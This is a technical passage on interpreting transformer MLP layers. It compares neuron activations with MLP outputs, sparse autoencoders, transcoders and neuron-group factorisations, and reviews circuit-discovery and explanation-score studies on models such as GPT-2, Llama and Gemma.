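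The same method also detects the concepts in the gates of the MLPs. We would expect this if the neurons wrote these patterns into the stream, but also if the gates and the stream encoded the same properties of the text. To show that the neurons write the patterns, one would have to trace the patterns through the columns of W_out, or change the neurons and see whether the signs in the stream change.

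### A basis that can be rotated away

Some directions in the stream, such as the rows of W_in, matter to the function the model computes. In a post about the preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Guda studies another, the unembedding row for the token the model predicts. It lies at about 84–87 degrees to the directions along which the stream varies most. If we rotate the stream and its matrices, all these directions rotate together and the angles between them stay the same, so they are properties of the model that don't depend on its coordinates. The outlier coordinates, by contrast, disappear in a rotated copy of the model that gives the same outputs.

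Engineers use this difference to compress language models. To save memory and time, they round each number to one of a few levels, such as 16 with 4 bits. The levels have to cover the largest value in a vector. If one coordinate is 20 and the rest are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, evenly spaced levels are almost 3 apart, and about 85% of the coordinates round to zero.

*QuaRot* (2024) solves this by merging rotations into the weight matrices before rounding. The rotations use Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size, so each outlier spreads evenly over many coordinates. Before rounding, the rotated model computes exactly what the original did. After rounding to 4 bits, it keeps 99% of the original's zero-shot accuracy.

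The MLP activations can have outliers too, but a rotation of h cannot be merged into W_in, so the model has to compute the rotation as an extra step each time it runs.

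## Interpreting features in MLP activations and MLP outputs

A single matrix maps the MLP activations h to the MLP output m, but only h has a neuron basis, so an analyst has to look for features differently in each.

### From the activations to the output

Let wᵢ be column i of W_out, the direction in which neuron i changes the residual stream. Leaving out the constant term that some models add,

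m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ.

In GPT-2 small, W_out takes 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so each coordinate of m is a weighted sum of 3,072 activations. An analyst who reads m along a direction d gets

d·m = Σᵢ hᵢ(wᵢ·d).

These dot products do not depend on the axes of m.

Projecting the MLP output onto wᵢ picks up other neurons' activations as well as neuron i's, because 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions can't all be orthogonal. The root-mean-square cosine between two of them is at least 0.031, and for random directions it is 0.036. If 300 other neurons are as active as neuron i and have random directions of the same length, these small overlaps add up to a typical error of about 60% of neuron i's activation.

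In general, m doesn't determine h. Take three neurons with output directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give m = (1, 1). In GPT-2 small, h can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without changing m. The model computes h from a vector x with 768 entries, so it doesn't produce every possible h, and someone who knows all the weights might be able to solve for x from m and then compute h. But this requires solving non-linear equations, which may have several solutions, and no linear readout of m can replace this calculation.

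*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures this effect in a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. It compares how well two methods recover these vectors: an SAE trained on m, and a transcoder, which is a wide, sparse layer trained to compute m from x. The average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 53% higher for the transcoder than for the SAE. This is consistent with the algebra, because x determines h but m may not.

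### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

The choice between h and m matters most in the search for circuits, small sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the units that make the small language model Pythia-70M choose "is" or "are" to match a subject. Fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. But they called any coordinate of a representation a neuron, and their MLP "neurons" were coordinates of m rather than h.

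Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and included the coordinates of h. Their procedure had four steps.

1. Take 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ in the number of the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars".
2. Measure how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the incorrect one.
3. Estimate how much each unit contributes to this difference. The first method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's value in ten steps from one sentence of the pair to the other, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change.
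4. Keep the units with the largest estimates and set all others to their mean over the dataset, which is called mean ablation. Test the result on 40 new pairs.

Let F be the average score difference when only a given set of units keeps its real values. Then

faithfulness = (F(circuit) − F(no units)) / (F(all units) − F(no units)).

Completeness is the same fraction computed for the units outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and a completeness of 0 because nothing outside it helps.

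At similar faithfulness and completeness, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, from *RelP* (2025). This method computes a single gradient while holding constant the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights, and the logistic factor in SiLU. It also halves the gradient through the product in a gated MLP, which would otherwise be counted twice. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with the SAEs.

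These 200 units are neuron–token pairs, so the same neuron at two tokens counts twice. A six-token input to Llama 3.1 8B has about 2.8 million such pairs, so the circuit contains a tiny fraction of them. The activations also gave the smaller circuits when the researchers chose units without using the altered sentences. Results were similar for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the gap in circuit size was again about a factor of 100 in the 2-billion-parameter model.

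*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an even smaller circuit for the same task in Pythia-1b, with 18 neurons and one attention head. At the subject, some neurons strengthen the signal for singular or plural. The head moves this signal to the position before the verb, where other neurons promote or suppress the matching verb forms. The paper does not claim that this is the model's complete mechanism.

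Agreement is a narrow task, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Choosing neurons by their descriptions makes the circuit look tidier than it is, but the interventions show that some individual neurons have specific effects.

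### Is the privileged basis the reason?

Arora and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that the factor of 100 arises because h has a privileged basis and m does not.

We can state more precisely what needs explaining. Let q be the gradient of the score difference with respect to m, and let Δh and Δm be the changes in the two vectors from one sentence of a pair to the other. Since Δm = W_outΔh,

Σₖ qₖΔmₖ = Σᵢ (wᵢ·q)Δhᵢ.

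The left side adds up the estimated effects of the output's coordinates, and the right side adds up those of the neurons. To first order, a layer therefore has the same total effect in both bases. Small circuits are possible when a few units account for most of that total. Arora and colleagues found that the estimates for neurons were more spread out and had more extreme values than those for the coordinates of m.

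MLP activations and MLP outputs also differ in their number of units, which is unrelated to the activation function. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates. If the effect were spread evenly in both bases, a circuit of neurons would need 3.5 times as many units as a circuit of output coordinates. The larger number of neurons alone would therefore make neuron circuits larger, which is the opposite of the result. But a larger set of directions is also more likely to include one that matches a feature, which is why SAEs use so many.

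A more serious problem is that the most influential output coordinates were heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the most influential neurons were spread more evenly through the model. A search that takes the largest estimates may use all its selections on late coordinates before it reaches the middle layers, where the neurons for the subject's grammatical number are. Relevance patching also improved the faithfulness of the output circuits, so the size of the gap depends partly on the attribution method.

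To control for both the number of units and the depth, we could rotate the activations by replacing h with Oh in every layer, adjust W_out to match, and run the same search on the rotated coordinates. Arora and colleagues compare different sites and SAEs but do not report this test. If the rotated circuits were much larger, the neuron axes would have to be the reason. Even then, the activation function might not be the only cause, because Adam also rescales the steps for W_in and W_out along these axes. Adam may also be a source of the outlier coordinates in the residual stream.

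Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) came closest to such a control in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, where they compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after multiplying the other model's activations in each layer by a random matrix, which approximates a rotation, and subtracted this baseline correlation from the original one. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same baseline at three points in training.

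Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium beat the rotated baseline by more than 0.5. The share was about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These "universal" neurons usually had clear meanings, such as one that was active after a comma and another that was active in medical texts. Their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as we would expect of a detector for a rare feature. The other neurons' pre-activations typically had a kurtosis of about 3, as we would expect of a sum of many unrelated features.

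This result is much less encouraging than the circuit results, but the two don't contradict each other. A circuit of 200 units needs only a few specialised neurons, and the model could also contain many neurons that mix features. A neuron can also be meaningful without a counterpart in another network, as in the image classifiers. The GPT-2 models use plain GELU layers, while Llama and Gemma use gated ones, so the shares may differ.

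### Explanation scores and where they come from

The opposing view is that most neurons are polysemantic and that learned directions make better units of analysis. The toy networks showed how training can produce polysemantic neurons. Even the agreement circuit contains one, a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B that has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive activations on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

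Researchers often use automated explanation scores to compare how interpretable neurons and features are. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron or feature and writes a description, and the score measures how well the description predicts where that neuron or feature is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), randomly chosen SAE features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were significantly more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons (100 of each). For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

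However, the SAE in that comparison was trained on the residual stream. A feature there could be a sum of contributions from several MLPs, so the lack of a matching neuron doesn't mean that any one of those MLPs computes in another basis. Comparisons at other sites give different results. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each neuron as if it were an SAE feature, with hᵢ as its strength and wᵢ as its direction, and finds neurons nearly as interpretable as SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how easily an evaluator could distinguish one unit's examples from those of others. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but clearly worse when they covered the whole range.

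| Study | Learned units | Model's own units | Clearer units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues (human ratings) | SAE features of attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream | coordinates at the same sites | learned |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | SAE features of the residual stream | MLP activations | learned |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, strongest activations | transcoder features | MLP activations | about equal |
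| Shabalin and Piotrowski, all activations | transcoder features | MLP activations | learned |

The first row gives little evidence about neurons in the strict sense, since no activation function acted directly on any of the coordinates. The last two rows show, as the toy networks and softmax linear units did, that a polysemantic neuron can look simple when judged by its strong activations.

The scores are also imperfect. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) notes that one common version uses very short excerpts and therefore favours units that are rarely active, as SAE features are by design. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models and of randomised copies, and found similar scores for both. A high score can therefore come from patterns in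 the text that are still present in the activations of a network that has learned nothing.

Comparing neurons with SAE features also can't establish whether the neuron axes are special, because both might be easier to interpret than random directions. Testing this requires scoring a third group in the same way, such as the coordinates of the rotated vector Oh. The rotated units were this third group in the image classifiers.

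### Neurons inside transcoders

Transcoders provide a different test of the neuron basis because they are trained only on the MLP's input and output, not on h. Their training data therefore doesn't directly identify the neuron axes. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether transcoders recover neurons anyway, using 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to decide which input direction to assign to a gated neuron. When its gate g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is approximately gu. As with a bilinear neuron, this product equals ((u + g)² − (u − g)²)/4. Large positive activations therefore come mainly from inputs along the sum of the neuron's two weight vectors, and large negative ones from inputs along their difference. Since these two directions are roughly perpendicular, they count each neuron as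 two units, one for each sign. This fits the layer-19 neuron above, whose positive and negative activations had different meanings.

A transcoder feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 9% of a transcoder's features met this condition, but they accounted for 64% of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, 37% of features met it, and they accounted for 83% of activations. Random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never match this closely. Early layers, however, had few neuron features.

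The remaining features were less reliable. Two transcoders with 32,000 features each, trained from different random seeds, shared about 9,800 features, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features each, they shared only 22,000, close to twice the layer's 10,240 neurons. The MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of its slopes at a given input, had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the Jacobian of the whole transcoder and with that of the neuron features alone, but only 0.05 with that of the other features.

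This is strong evidence that neurons matter to the function the MLP computes, but weaker evidence that each neuron corresponds to a single feature. The theorem about GELU networks showed that the function of a plain GELU layer determines its neurons' input and output directions. A good imitation might therefore have to recover the neurons even if each one mixed unrelated features.

The number of neuron features also depends partly on how the transcoder was initialized. In one of the two training set-ups, many non-neuron features stayed close to their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the input directions at the neurons instead, the share of features whose input direction had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%.

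Some transcoder features represent something that no single neuron does. For 76% of the 1,500 two-word phrases tested, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for the chosen neuron. Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons to translate the Russian word for "red", while the transcoder combined two to four neurons into cleaner "red" features. It is still unclear whether the model itself treats such a combination as a unit.

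### Groups of neurons

If a concept uses several neurons, an analyst can also look for groups in h directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, put the MLP activations for many tokens side by side in a matrix A and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y.

Each column of Z is a pattern across neurons, and each column of Y gives the strengths of the patterns at one token. The patterns can contain negative values, but their strengths cannot. This method is called semi-non-negative matrix factorisation. Shafran and colleagues also set all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero, so each pattern involves few neurons. Multiplying a pattern by W_out gives its direction in m.

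They tested 100 to 400 patterns per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small. Over three quarters of the patterns responded more to sentences about their supposed concept than to neutral ones. Public SAEs trained on MLP outputs did about as well, while SAEs trained on the same activations with the same number of features did worse. The patterns were also better than both kinds of SAE at steering Llama and Gemma towards a concept while keeping the text fluent.

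The comparison with the public SAEs may favour the patterns, because a method limited to 100 patterns is likely to pick up broad, common concepts, while a random feature from a large SAE can be very narrow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the method competitive in small evaluations but says that large, systematic comparisons are still lacking.

Most of this method doesn't use the neuron basis, so these results aren't necessarily further support for it. If we rotate the activations A by O, the approximation becomes OA ≈ (OZ)Y, with the same error and the same strengths Y. Only the step that removes small entries depends on the axes. We could test whether the neuron basis helps by comparing how much that step increases the error before and after a rotation. An SAE trained on h has the same rotational symmetry, apart from any effect of its optimiser, because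 its input and output weights can rotate with the data.

The most informative experiment used the days of the week in GPT-2 Large. The patterns for the seven days shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had some neurons specific to it. Amplifying the core neurons raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. A core neuron thus contributes to a more general concept, so it is neither monosemantic for "Monday" nor a random mixture.

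A single neuron's output direction can also combine several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits the weights of individual neurons into several parts. The method rotates a weight vector until it strongly affects the scores of a few tokens and barely affects most others, as measured by kurtosis across the vocabulary. Removing one part selectively disabled one of the neuron's concepts. The method needs no text, and it does not depend on the axes of the residual stream because it measures kurtosis over tokens.

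### What the learned units leave out

An SAE reproduces its input only approximately. In Marks and colleagues' work, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They included the error at each site and token as a possible unit of the circuit, and removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model. Arora and colleagues also allowed error terms in their SAE circuits. But *RelP* warns that an error term is not comparable to a single neuron because it is an entire vector, and counting it as one unit makes an SAE circuit look smaller than it is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* leaves the error unchanged when it removes an SAE feature, so the model can still use anything the SAE failed to capture.

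The contributions hᵢwᵢ add up to exactly m only if we keep all the neurons, so defenders of neurons can claim that h has no such error only in that case. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the squared error was larger than the variance of the MLP output, probably because this model normalises the output again. They then trained a linear map to correct the output of the neurons they kept. With this correction, the model's next-token predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders, although the error in m was still higher than with transcoders. A small error in m therefore doesn't reliably show that a replacement preserves what the model does, and an analyst should measure both the error in m and the change in the model's predictions.

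Feature splitting is another difficulty. A feature in a small SAE, such as one for days of the week, may split into several narrower features in a larger one. *SAEBench* (2025) found that larger SAEs generally reconstruct better and have clearer individual features, but some designs get worse at isolating a concept as they grow. Critics take splitting as a sign that SAE features depend partly on the SAE's size. Shafran and colleagues disagree and suggest that splitting may reflect how the model builds specific concepts from shared neurons. The weekday experiment supports their explanation for weekday features, since the general and specific neurons had different effects. The experiment doesn't explain the features that changed when only the transcoder's random seed changed.

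### Working at each site

An analyst can use pre-activations to check whether a neuron's input crosses the bend in its activation function on the texts of interest. If it doesn't, the neuron's axis matters little for those texts. The analyst can also change a single neuron's input at this point, whereas adding a vector to the residual stream usually changes other neurons' inputs too.

Neurons are a sensible first set of units for interpreting MLP activations, and using them requires no extra training. An analyst should treat positive and negative values of gated neurons separately and multiply each activation by the length of wᵢ before comparing neurons. Examples from the whole range of activations will reveal meanings that are missing from the strongest ones. If a neuron has several meanings or a concept involves several neurons, a transcoder, an SAE or a matrix factorisation may help, particularly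 in early layers. Anyone who claims that the neuron axes are special should repeat the measurement on a randomly rotated h and report both results.

At the output, an analyst should study directions instead of coordinates. Useful directions include the wᵢ, the unembedding rows for particular tokens, and directions learned by an SAE. For any such direction d, neuron i contributes exactly hᵢ(wᵢ·d) to m·d. Large contributions with opposite signs can cancel, as they do in the opposite pairs of the worked example, so it helps to check their sum before removing neurons one at a time. Removing the direction wᵢ from m also removes what the other neurons contributed along wᵢ, so it differs from switching off neuron i.
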